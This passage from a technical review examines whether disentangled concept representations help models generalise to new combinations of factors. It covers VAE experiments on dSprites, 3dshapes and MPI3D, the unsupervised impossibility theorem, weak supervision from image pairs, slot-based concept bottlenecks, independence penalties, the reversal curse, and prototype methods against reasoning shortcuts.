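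Mahinpei and colleagues had tried a similar idea, adding one unlabelled unit to a soft model, but the unit didn't reliably learn the missing concept and the named concepts kept leaking. The results probably differ because a soft score can always carry extra information, whereas Havasi and colleagues' named concepts pass on only a yes or a no.

Parisini and colleagues point out that the final layer may come to rely almost entirely on an unnamed channel, in which case the named concepts explain very little. Havasi and colleagues' model can also make predictions without the channel, by averaging over the channel's likely values given the named concepts. A user who needs an answer that the named concepts fully explain can choose this mode, but loses the accuracy that the channel added.

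## Whether separated representations generalise to new combinations

A bird-recognition model that infers tail colour from the head will fail on a bird with an unusual combination of head and tail. Many researchers expected separated concepts to prevent such failures, because a network that has learned "red" and "cube" separately should recognise a red cube even if it has never seen one. Since 2016, researchers have tested this mostly on generated images in which they know every property.

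### Why a red cube should be easy

Suppose images vary in colour, shape and size, each with ten possible values. A network that learns each of the 1,000 combinations as a whole has to see most of them, while three separate detectors have only 30 values to learn between them.

If the factorisation that defines disentanglement holds for every possible image, a model that reads colour and shape correctly in training must also read them correctly in new combinations of the colours and shapes it has seen. For example, a model might be trained on red balls and blue cubes but no red cubes. Its colour output depends only on the true colour, so it must be "red" for a red cube, as it was for a red ball. Its shape output depends only on the true shape, so it must be "cube", as it was for a blue cube. But this proof assumes that the factorisation holds for red cubes too, which can't be checked with training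 images that include none.

To test generalisation, researchers withhold some combinations of the images' true properties, called *factors*, train a model on the rest, and then show it the missing ones. The usual data sets are dSprites (flat shapes), 3dshapes (an object in a coloured room) and MPI3D (objects on a robot arm, with seven factors). Most of the models are *variational autoencoders* (VAEs), in which an encoder compresses the image into a few numbers, called *latents*, and a decoder redraws the image from them. Extra penalties push the latents to vary independently, but without labels or other hints, nothing guarantees that they match the true factors.

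### Early successes

The 2016 paper *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* argued that a model that captures the structure of the data should be able to recombine factor values it has already learned. Two later papers supported this. In *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018), a model trained without certain handwritten digits, such as thick 7s or narrow 0s, could still redraw them. In *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019), a VAE with this decoder almost perfectly handled a shape in a region of positions missing from training, while a standard VAE had highly entangled latents.

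These results don't isolate the effect of separation. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) objected in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* that the digit experiment never varied the degree of disentanglement, so an entangled model might have done just as well.

van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, did vary it. They trained 360 VAEs on versions of dSprites and 3dshapes, then trained 3,600 reasoning networks on the resulting latents. Each puzzle showed a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing, and the network had to choose the right image from six. For the first 20,000 training steps, networks with more disentangled latents were clearly more accurate. After 100,000 steps, the strong correlation had disappeared. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020)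 repeated the experiment on 3dshapes and also found a benefit only with few samples.

"Few" is relative here, because each step used 32 new puzzles, so 20,000 steps used 640,000. The study also withheld no combinations from the encoders. It is good evidence that separation speeds up later learning, but it doesn't show how an encoder would handle a red cube if there were none in its training data.

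### A robot arm and a cube of a different colour

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, came closer to such a test. They generated a million images of a robot finger and a cube, varying seven factors such as joint angles and the cube's colour, and added 1,809 photographs of the real robot. They trained 1,080 VAEs, then trained predictors to infer the factors from the latents. In one test, they trained the predictors only on images with a red cube, then measured how well they predicted the other factors when the cube was a different colour.

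Separating concepts can help a predictor handle combinations it was not trained on. Let a be a joint angle and c the cube's colour, with c = 0 for red. If the latents are a + c and a − c, a predictor trained only on red cubes can use the first latent as the angle, because a + c = a when c = 0. For any other colour, its answer is off by c. If the latents are a and c, the second is constant during training, so the predictor learns to use the first, which is correct for every colour.

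Dittadi and colleagues found that disentanglement was a good indicator of how well the predictor would perform on images unlike those it was trained on. In the red-cube test, however, the encoder had already been trained on all the colours, so only the predictor was tested on something new. Other tests used images that were new to the encoder, such as the real photographs.

*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) uses the same distinction but argues more cautiously that disentanglement affects generalisation in a less straightforward way than people usually assume. It suggests that encoders stop separating the factors when the data differ from what they were trained on. One VAE disentangled the factors perfectly in training, but when the input had an unfamiliar colour, it reconstructed the scene in colours from its training set.

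### Factors that occur together

Factors in real data are rarely independent. People with long feet, for example, tend to be tall. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models to find out what such correlations do. They drew pairs of factor values with probability

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²),

where α matches the two scales and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation.

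They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a standard VAE can match data with correlated factors exactly only if its latents are entangled. This is because a standard VAE assumes that its latents are independent. If one latent encoded foot length and the other height, the model would generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur in the data.

The table gives an entanglement score, averaged over models, for the correlated pair. The last column shows the typical score for the other pairs under the strongest correlation.

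| Data and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3dshapes: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Stronger correlation meant more entanglement on all three data sets, though the effect was large only on 3dshapes. There, one latent typically encoded size and angle increasing together, and another encoded the difference between them. A linear correction based on 100 labelled images cut the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, so the latents still held much of the information needed to tell the two factors apart.

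Träuble and colleagues then tested one of these entangled models on images of large objects at small viewing angles, a combination absent from training, and it reconstructed them correctly. In a plot of the two latents, the training images formed a skewed grid, and the new images extended that grid. The researchers examined only a few models this closely, but one is enough to show that a network can handle new combinations without separated latents.

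### Separated models that fail

Montero and colleagues found the opposite case in 2021, models with highly separated latents that could not handle new combinations. They withheld images in three ways:

- **One combination of all the factors.** The dSprites training set lacked small ellipses in one corner at certain rotations, which is one of 243 groups of images.
- **Every combination of some factors.** The model never saw a square in the right half of the image, which removes a sixth of the data. It did see squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
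- **A range of values.** The model never saw any shape on the right.

Six VAEs with different degrees of disentanglement all handled the first gap and all failed on the other two. The third is hardly a fair test of recombination, because the training data included nothing on the right-hand side. The second gap is the red cube case. Entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape from training at that position. A decoder that received the true factor values, and so had perfectly separated inputs, also failed to draw the missing combination.

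A model may have little need to recombine factors to redraw an image, so the researchers also trained one on a harder task. It received two images and an instruction such as "take the shape from the second", and had to draw the result. The errors are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

| What training lacked | Disentanglement | Error in training | Error on missing images |
|---|---|---|---|
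| One combination of all factors | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Every combination of some factors | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| A range of values | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The researchers concluded that the models succeed only when the missing images closely resemble ones they were trained on. But an incorrect drawing doesn't show whether the encoder encoded the square incorrectly or the decoder couldn't draw it.

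### Reading the factors instead of drawing them

In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested generalisation without requiring models to draw images. Each model had to report an image's factor values after training on about 30% of the data. They tested more than 2,000 models from 17 approaches, including VAEs, ordinary supervised networks and networks pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet.

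All the models did worse on new combinations and new values than on a random test set, and the drop was largest on the MPI3D dataset. Pretraining helped there on average but didn't eliminate the drop. When a factor took a value outside its training range, models tended to predict a value closer to the training average. They usually still predicted the other factors correctly, so they had some of the modularity that separation is supposed to provide.

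Across the VAE-type models, disentanglement correlated with accuracy at 0.63, yet as a group these models did worse than ordinary supervised networks. The way Schott and colleagues measured disentanglement may explain part of this apparent contradiction. They computed the score on both training and test images, so a high score partly means that the encoder's representations stayed separated on the test images. When they replaced the encoder with an ideal one whose representations were separated on the test images by construction, the predictor reached an R² of at least 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

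### Where the encoder puts an unseen square

Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, looked for the error inside the model. They used the task with two images and an instruction, which produces highly disentangled latents, and plotted where the encoder placed the combinations left out of training. The encoder misplaced them, shifting them towards combinations from training.

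However, some combinations caused no trouble. The table compares models from the same family. Its errors are squared differences between pixels and can be compared only within a data set.

| Missing from training | Disentanglement | Error in training | Error on missing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: squares on the right | 0.98 | 2.0 | 45.1 |
| 3dshapes: pills in blue or purple | 1.00 | 5.9 | 214.4 |
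| 3dshapes: certain pairs of floor and wall colours | 0.97 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| MPI3D: cylinders at certain arm positions | 0.98 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| MPI3D: cylinders or spheres on a salmon background | 0.97 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Montero and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the factors *interact*, meaning that they jointly determine the same pixels. The colour of the floor affects only floor pixels, so an encoder can read it from those pixels and ignore the wall. In dSprites, whether a pixel is white depends on shape and position together, so an encoder that has learned what squares look like on the left may not have learned what they look like on the right.

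Interaction between factors doesn't fully explain when models fail. Horizontal and vertical position interact too, but a model trained on circles everywhere except the middle of the image could draw circles in the middle. It failed when the missing region was the top right corner, which had no examples beyond it. It also failed in the middle once the data included a second shape. Schott and colleagues never withheld combinations that involve shape, which may be one reason their models did fairly well on new combinations in 3dshapes.

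The most important experiment for neurosymbolic AI drops the decoder and trains the encoder on the true value of every factor, making the encoder a concept extractor with complete concept supervision. It still misplaces right-hand squares, blue pills and the missing cylinders, again shifting them towards familiar combinations. So the failure doesn't depend on the decoder or on a lack of labels.

Later papers mostly agree with the negative findings. In *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022), baseline models shown a new pair of colour and shape often got the colour right but drew the shape paired with that colour in training. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) trained several hundred VAEs and found that classifiers built on their latents often identified new pairs of shape and size no better than chance. In August 2026, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*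 still described the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation as unclear, and singled out interacting factors as the hard case. It binds each value explicitly to a role, such as "yellow" to "colour", so that a network can look up the shape of the yellow object.

### The reversal curse

A language model that learns "Anna Reed's husband is Paul Hill" in training often can't say who Paul Hill's wife is. This failure, called the *reversal curse*, may involve entanglement. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace it to two causes. The first is inconsistency, meaning that the network represents Paul Hill differently when it reads his name than when it predicts it. The second is entanglement, by which they mean that learning about one person disturbs what the network has stored about another.

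Their argument for entanglement starts from the layer that turns a name into an internal representation. Let a and b represent two people, let αᵢ and βᵢ be the activity of unit i for each name, and let vᵢ be that unit's output weights. Then a = Σ αᵢvᵢ and b = Σ βᵢvᵢ. Training can't change a directly, only the shared weights vᵢ. If L is the loss and η the step size, one step of gradient descent changes a by

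Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b.

The first term is the correction meant for a, and the second is the correction meant for b. If the names activate no units in common, α·β is zero, and so is the second term. If each name activates two units and they share one, with all activities equal to 1, then ‖α‖² = 2 and α·β = 1, so b's correction affects a half as strongly as a's own. People with similar names therefore interfere with each other, and the effect builds up over layers.

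In the experiment, small transformers learned facts about one group of invented people in both directions and facts about a second group in one direction only. They then had to reverse the second group's facts. When every person had a separate learnable vector instead of a name, the models' mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first, was between 0.81 and 0.98. When people had two-part names that shared parts with other names, accuracy was 0.0% in every design that used ordinary next-word prediction.

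Wang and Sun then addressed the two causes in turn. To reduce inconsistency, they made the model predict the representation of the person instead of the words of the name. The model could then reverse facts, but it did worse when it had more layers or when more people shared each part of a name, as expected from the gradient argument. Replacing part of the network with a *memory layer*, which in effect stores each name separately, greatly improved the results. A conventional network with almost the same number of parameters did much worse, so extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement.

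The memory layer did not help a model that still predicted words, so inconsistency is the main obstacle and entanglement a further one. The remedy also relies on each name belonging to exactly one person, and would impede learning if people had several names. The entanglement here is interference during learning, which is different from a "red light" concept that responds to pedestrians. Wang and Sun consider shared structure between concepts harmless, and often useful, as long as it doesn't disrupt learning.

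### Is the encoder or the entanglement to blame?

The image experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they differ in which part of the system meets the new combination.

| Experiment | Latents separated in training? | New to the encoder? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dittadi and colleagues: red cubes, then other colours | varied | no | disentanglement predicts success |
| Schott and colleagues: ideal encoder | yes, and on test images | no, ideal by construction | near-perfect |
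| Montero and colleagues: floor and wall colours | yes | yes | success |
| Montero and colleagues: shape and position | yes | yes | failure |
| Träuble and colleagues: size and viewing angle | no | yes | success in the models examined |

The first two rows support the view that entanglement causes the failures, since whatever comes after the encoder generalises better from separated inputs. The last two support the view that the encoder causes them. Separation in training didn't ensure generalisation to squares on the right, and generalisation to large objects at small angles didn't require it. For interacting factors, the evidence for the second view is stronger, especially the encoder that failed despite having every label.

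The two views also use "separated" differently. If an encoder classifies a square correctly on the left but as an ellipse on the right, its shape output depends on position. The encoder is therefore entangled under the factorisation applied to all images, but a score computed on the training images can't detect this. Full separation would guarantee generalisation, as in the proof about the red cube, but training examples alone can't establish that separation is full. Processing the parts of an image separately can establish this for two digits, but not for the shape and colour of one object.

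The case for separation is weaker in one respect for a system with symbolic rules on top. Dittadi and colleagues' predictors had to learn from data how to use the latents, as does the final layer of a concept bottleneck model, but a written rule does not. "Stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" already covers every combination of the two, so the system doesn't need separation to help it generalise at that stage.

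However, the rule can't correct for an encoder that misreads the scene. Suppose every pedestrian in the training data appears in daylight. Darkness and a pedestrian's appearance affect the same pixels, so the encoder may miss a pedestrian at night even if its training labels were perfect and its concepts looked fully separated in training. The rule then outputs "go". Checking for unusual combinations of concepts may not catch the mistake, because these encoders tend to mistake new combinations for ones they have seen before, and an empty road at night is an ordinary combination.

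## Training methods that try to enforce separation

An extractor can separate concepts on every training image and still confuse them when they appear in a new combination. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the network's structure, adding a term to the training loss, or correcting the concepts after training. All these methods need information or assumptions beyond the images, because images alone don't determine which set of concepts is correct.

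### What unlabelled images leave open

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for images generated from two or more independent, continuous factors, such as the brightness and size of a shape. Let z be the vector of factors, with density p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d). The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although changing any one factor changes every component of f(z):

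∂f_i(z)/∂z_j ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every z.

A model that treats f(z) as the underlying factors generates the same images with the same probabilities as a model that uses z, so a method that receives only images can't determine which model is correct. If its representation is disentangled with respect to one set of factors, it is entangled with respect to the other.

The proof builds f in four steps:

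1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Turn each percentile into the matching value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Multiply the vector by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries.
4. Undo the second step, then the first.

The third step leaves the distribution unchanged because the joint distribution of independent standard normal variables is the same in every direction. One matrix from the proof turns (a, b) into (0.8a − 0.6b, −0.6a − 0.8b). The table applies it to brightness and size, both uniform between 0 and 1.

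| Brightness, size | After step 2 | After step 3 | New pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.84, 0.50 | 1, 0 | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.79, 0.27 |
| 0.50, 0.84 | 0, 1 | −0.6, −0.8 | 0.27, 0.21 |

Only brightness differs between the first two rows, but both new numbers change.

Yes-or-no concepts are a partial exception. If red lights appear in 30% of scenes and pedestrians independently in 20%, the four combinations have frequencies of 56%, 24%, 14% and 6%. The network can then rearrange the combinations and keep its two concepts independent only by swapping the concepts or swapping yes and no within a concept. But this requires the true concepts to be independent and the network to treat all images of a combination alike. It also fails if each concept is present in exactly half the scenes, because "exactly one of the two is present" is then independent of either concept.

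The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, since a network's design may happen to favour the true factors. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders (VAEs), using six methods, seven data sets and 50 random seeds per setting. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%.

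The study also did not find a way to pick out the good runs without labels. The best settings chosen with labels on one seed matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same data set and metric, and 59.3% of the time on a different data set.

### Pairs of images that differ in a few ways

Images often come in related pairs, such as neighbouring video frames that may show the same street before and after a pedestrian steps out. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* proves that such pairs can be enough to learn disentangled representations, even if nobody records which factors changed.

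Size stays at 0.50 in the first two rows of the table above. Between these rows, only one true factor changes, but two of the new numbers do. A model that has to describe this pair with only one changed number can't use the rotated description.

The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that each pair differs in a known, fixed number of them, and that an image determines its factors smoothly. For every factor, there must also be two pairs whose unchanged factors have only that one in common. With unlimited data, any model that meets these constraints and reproduces the distribution of pairs has disentangled factors, up to their order and scale. Because the order is undetermined, someone still has to find out which output represents a given factor, such as size.

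The practical method does not assume that the number of changes is known. For each pair of images, it measures how much the encoder's distribution for each latent differs between the two, and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest difference. It treats every latent below the threshold as unchanged and gives both images the average of their two distributions for that latent. With differences of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, the threshold is 1.55, so the method averages the first two latents and keeps the third as it was.

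One study compared 6,000 models trained on pairs of images with 9,000 trained on single images, using five data sets. The models trained on pairs were consistently more disentangled, and their reconstruction error was good enough for choosing among them without labels. The method worked best when few factors changed between the two images. Specifying which factor had changed usually helped when no others had, but made the results worse when others had changed too.

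The researchers created these pairs artificially by resampling some factors independently. On a real road, factors may change together. If pedestrians step out only when the light turns red, both factors change or neither does, so no pair shares just one of them and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Reading each object separately

A more direct approach is to give the network only one object at a time. This design removed every shortcut from three-bit parity and digit addition, but in those tasks the researchers knew where each digit was. Using photographs would require finding the objects first.

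An object detector can separate the objects in an image if it has learned the relevant kinds of object. *Slot attention* is an alternative that doesn't need labelled boxes. It divides an image among a fixed number of vectors, called slots, and training encourages each slot to describe one object.

Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026), in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning*, use slots in a system called D-OCB, released in August 2026. It divides the description of each object into blocks for properties such as colour and shape, and predicts each property from its own block. The training loss has three parts:

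L = L_recon + λ₁ · L_concept + λ₂ · L_orth.

The first part of the training loss measures how well the system reconstructs its input, the second measures errors on the few available concept labels, and the third penalises correlations between blocks. During training, the system also moves capacity from properties it predicts well to those it predicts badly.

The reasoning comes in a separate second stage, after the concepts are fixed. Errors in the final answers therefore never change the concepts, which removes the training pressure toward reasoning shortcuts. However, the answers also can't help correct the concepts.

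On CLEVR, a data set of rendered objects, D-OCB with a strong pretrained image encoder reached a mean concept accuracy of 77.1% when 1% of the images (700) were labelled and 93.8% when 15% were. Accuracy was lowest for colour, at 36.7% and 84.6%. SlotVAE-KL, a similar slot-based model, reached means of 75.3% and 89.2%. The two systems differ in several ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of the correlation penalty.

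CLEVR-Hans3 is a harder test. Its training images contain misleading associations, such as a shape that always has the same colour. The test images don't contain these associations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | Concept labels | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | none | 100.0 | 70.3 |
| Earlier neurosymbolic system | all | 98.5 | 81.7 |
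| αILP | all | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| NEUMANN | all | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| D-OCB | 1% | 72.8 | 71.2 |
| D-OCB | 5% | 98.2 | 97.0 |
| D-OCB | 15% | 98.7 | 98.4 |

With labels for 5% of the images, D-OCB did about as well as αILP and NEUMANN, two logical reasoning systems for images, did with all the labels. D-OCB therefore needed far fewer labels, but the result is weaker evidence that the penalty helps, since the two older systems show no drop on the test images either. A small drop can also mean that a model does equally badly on the training and test images. On the related CLEVR-Hans7 task, D-OCB with a weaker image encoder and 1% of the labels scored 22.8% in training and 22.2% in the test.

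### Penalties on dependence

A penalty leaves the network's structure alone and makes some kinds of dependence costly. The VAE methods that Locatello and colleagues tested include two that penalise the *total correlation* of the latents,

KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) · … · q(z_d)),

where q(z) is the distribution of the latents over the whole data set. The penalty is zero exactly when the latents are independent. It needs no labels, but the rotated factors are independent too, so it can't distinguish them from the true ones.

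The penalties didn't always reduce correlation in the values that later tasks use. A VAE's encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent. Training uses random samples from the distribution they define, while later tasks normally use the means. Stronger penalties generally made the samples less correlated but the means *more* correlated. The exception was a method that penalises correlation between the means directly.

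Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, use a penalty to remove irrelevant features, such as the background behind a bird, from a concept embedding model. An extra encoder computes a side channel ẑ, meant to hold everything about the image that the concepts don't describe. For N images, the penalty is

L = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_m y_{i,m} log ŝ_{i,m} + β · HSIC(ẑ, C̃).

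The first term is adversarial. Here y_{i,m} is 1 if image i shows species m and 0 otherwise, and ŝ_{i,m} is the probability that a classifier assigns to that species from ẑ alone. The classifier learns to minimize this term. The gradient changes sign before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to maximize the term. If the encoder succeeds, ẑ is useless for identifying the species.

The second term measures whether the side channel depends on the concept embeddings C̃. HSIC stands for the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which for n images is

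HSIC = tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)².

K is a table of how similar each pair of images is in ẑ, L is the same table for C̃, and multiplying by H subtracts the averages. The result is large if pairs that are similar in ẑ are also similar in C̃. With a suitable measure of similarity, such as a Gaussian kernel, it detects nonlinear dependence that a correlation would miss. The weight β starts at zero and grows during training. Another part of the loss requires a decoder to rebuild the image's features from ẑ and C̃ together, because otherwise an empty side channel would satisfy both terms.

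This separates the concepts from the background, but not from each other. HSIC treats all the concept embeddings as one block, so "tail colour" can still depend on the head. The adversarial term may also encourage leakage, because, as Cai and colleagues explain, it forces information about the species into the concepts. For example, if water in the background helps to identify a seabird, the side channel is not allowed to hold that information. The decoder still needs it, so it can only go into the concept embeddings.

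The model still outperformed an ordinary concept embedding model on birds with random new backgrounds, identifying the species correctly in 64.1% of images compared with 60.2%. Both had scored between 79% and 80% on the original backgrounds, so most of the drop in accuracy remained. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 79.6% on the original bird images, which is within the margin of error, and from 50.1% to 46.8% on CelebA's photographs of faces.

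Part of the improvement came from a second technique, which moves the embedding of each concept present in an image towards that concept's average embedding over all images that contain it. If the embedding moved all the way to the average, "black wing" would have the same embedding for every black-winged bird and could not carry information about the species. The technique is a mild form of *swapping*, in which a model exchanges part of its description between two images. If two images both show something red, exchanging their colour parts should not change what a decoder draws.

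Swapping requires knowing which property the images share. A model can also pass the swap test by storing all the information in the shape part and leaving the colour part empty, since exchanging two empty parts changes nothing. Training therefore also needs pairs that differ only in colour, where the decoder must draw the new colour after a swap.

Contrastive training, which reduced collapse on the odd-or-even task without improving the concepts, has a similar limitation. It also pushes the descriptions of different images apart, but distinct descriptions can still mix colour with shape.

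### Making concept directions orthogonal after training

Some methods leave the trained network unchanged. They use labelled examples to find a direction for each concept in the network's internal space, then adjust the directions until they are at right angles to each other. This takes little computation because it needs only some linear algebra and no retraining.

However, orthogonal directions don't necessarily give separate concepts. Suppose a network stores two concepts as

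r = G₁ · (1, 0) + G₂ · (0.6, 0.8).

Reading r along (1, 0) gives G₁ + 0.6G₂, a mixture of the two concepts. The standard procedure keeps the first direction and removes the second direction's component along it, which leaves the direction (0, 1). Reading along (0, 1) gives 0.8G₂, which depends only on the second concept, but the reading for the first concept is still G₁ + 0.6G₂. Processing the concepts in the other order would isolate the first and leave the second mixed.

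The directions that read each concept without interference from the other are (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1). These are not orthogonal, so requiring orthogonal directions rules out the correct solution here. A better method transforms the whole space so that the directions in which the network stores the concepts become orthogonal, but this requires knowing those directions.

*Whitening* rescales the space until its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Any rotation of a whitened space is also white, so the ambiguity in the impossibility theorem remains, and labels are needed to resolve it. A few labels can be enough when the concepts are mixed linearly. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to fit a linear correction that halved an entanglement score, but no linear correction can recover values that the network has collapsed together.

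### Separation, pretraining and prototypes on Kandinsky patterns

Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared several of these ideas on the Kand-Logic task in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Each input has three images with three objects each. Each object is a square, circle or triangle coloured red, yellow or blue. The answer is "yes" if all three images have the same kind of pattern in shape or in colour, where the possible patterns are all the same, all different, or exactly two alike.

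An object detector cut out the nine objects, and the network processed each one on its own. Some versions also had separate branches for shape and colour. Several versions used one labelled image for each combination of shape and colour. Pretraining used more than 150 altered copies of each labelled image, but the prototypes in the table used only the originals. The table gives F1 scores for concepts, then for answers, averaged over ten runs.

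| Method | Logic Tensor Networks | Semantic Loss | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate objects | 0.32 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.33 | 0.26 / 0.37 |
| Separate objects and branches | 0.22 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.33 | 0.25 / 0.33 |
| Separate objects, pretraining | 0.56 / 0.43 | 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.58 / 0.44 |
| Separate objects and branches, labels during training | 0.52 / 0.36 | 0.60 / 0.33 | 0.68 / 0.62 |
| Separate objects and branches, pretraining | 0.90 / 0.74 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.91 / 0.80 |
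| Prototypes | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.99 |

Without labels, separation did almost nothing, and adding separate branches made the concepts slightly worse. After pretraining on labelled examples, which gave the concepts their meanings, the same branches raised the concept score by about 33 points.

Prototypes scored only zero to three points higher than the best pretrained models on concept quality. They improved the answers more, especially for DeepProbLog, whose score rose from 0.80 to 0.99. Each answer depends on nine objects, so a few concept errors can make many answers wrong.

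### Why separation worked for parity and sums

Separated networks always learned the right concepts in the experiments on three-bit parity and digit addition, which seems to contradict these failures. Those experiments differ from the failed cases in two ways.

The earlier experiments kept only models that had learned the task almost perfectly. On the Kandinsky patterns, the separated models without labels hardly learned it. Their answer accuracy was about 50% and their F1 score was 0.33, which is what a model scores by always giving the same answer when both answers are equally common. These models were too far from the optimum to count as shortcuts, and the counting theorem does not cover them.

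Better training would not have been enough, because the rule depends only on whether colours match, not on which colours they are. A network can permute the three colour names in 6 ways and the three shape names in 6 ways without changing any answer, so there are at least 36 separated solutions, and only one has the right names. The number doubles if the colour branch can read shape and the shape branch can read colour. A shared network has no such freedom in digit addition or three-bit parity.

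In the benchmark by Bortolotti and colleagues, DeepProbLog answered the Kandinsky task well despite learning bad concepts. Separation alone should therefore be enough for good concepts only if the rule and the data determine every concept's name and training comes close to the optimum. The parity and addition tasks met both conditions.

### How prototypes keep concepts in place

A prototype model represents each concept value c by the average μ_c of its labelled examples in the network's internal space. If the network f maps an image x to a point in that space, the probability of c is

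p(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − μ_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖f(x) − μ_c′‖²),

where the sum covers all the values of that concept. The nearest prototype gets the highest probability. Training alternates between classifying the labelled examples and fitting the answers through the rules, and recomputes the prototypes as the network changes.

The paper attributes the success to how the rules change f(x), because each correction depends on how close the image already is to each prototype. But an ordinary softmax layer produces a correction of the same form, with learned weights in place of the prototypes. The important difference is probably that those weights can move freely. An ordinary network can swap the meanings of 4 and 9 by swapping two sets of weights. A prototype network would have to place the other 4s near the labelled 9 and the other 9s near the labelled 4, even though they look different.

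Pretraining may have been less reliable than prototypes because it gives the network a good starting point, but nothing keeps the concepts there once training on the answers begins. On MNIST-EvenOdd, whose few digit sums allow many misreadings, models pretrained with one labelled image per digit had concept scores between 0.39 and 0.55, while prototypes scored between 0.95 and 0.98. Repeating the pretraining before every round of training raised the score to 0.94 for the Semantic Loss and 0.81 for DeepProbLog, which suggests that drift was a large part of the problem. It didn't help Logic Tensor Networks, which scored 0.19.

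The paper also proves that one labelled example per value can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence. The proof assumes that the images form clean clusters. Every image of a 4 must be closest to the same prototype, and images of different digits must be closest to different prototypes. The assumption allows a cluster to have the wrong name, which a single label corrects, but it excludes collapse.

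Clustering can fail if examples of one concept look very different. Pedestrians in daylight and pedestrians at night may form two clusters, and a labelled example from the first gives little information about the second. Clustering also becomes unreliable if a value has no labelled example. The method then puts that value's prototype at a random position near the average of the others. On the Kandinsky patterns, DeepProbLog's concept score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 with one unlabelled value and to 0.42 with two.

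### What separation costs on real scenes

Improving a model's concepts can worsen its final predictions. On the BDD-OIA driving data, adding prototypes to DeepProbLog reduced its collapse score from 0.82 to 0.35, but raised its concept F1 only from 0.08 to 0.16 and lowered its action F1 from 0.61 to 0.41. Cai and colleagues found no such trade-off on bird and face data.

The researchers labelled only 126 frames for all 21 concepts, a total of 2,646 yes-or-no labels. But some concepts are so rare that a small sample contains few examples of them. "No lane on the left", for instance, is present in 100 of the 16,080 training frames.

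A penalty on dependence can make predictions less accurate if the real properties are related. Cai and colleagues note that birds with black heads often have black backs, so they don't enforce separation between concepts. Suppose each property is present in half of the photographs, and in 90% of them the two are either both present or both absent. If the model always predicts "black head" correctly and a penalty makes its "black back" prediction completely independent of that, the "black back" prediction can be right at most 60% of the time. The model has to predict a black back equally often for birds with and without black heads, although the true rates are 90% and 10%.

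Penalising all dependence between learned concepts is misguided, because disentanglement does not require them to be independent. Perfectly correct concepts are disentangled even when the properties they represent are strongly correlated. To penalise only the harmful dependence, training would have to compare birds whose backs have the same true colour, which requires concept labels.

Architectures that process objects one by one have trouble with scenes that don't divide into objects. Tiwari and colleagues note that their system must be given a maximum number of objects in advance and loses fine detail, so it performs worse on highly textured images. Some driving concepts also can't be recognised from any single object. For example, a road is clear if it contains no cars, people or other obstacles.

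For BDD-OIA, *Right for the Right Reasons* used a separate network for each of the 21 concepts and described this design as disentangled by construction. Separate networks do stop the concepts from sharing weights, but every network received the same summary of the whole frame, so the "red light" network's output can still depend on pedestrians.

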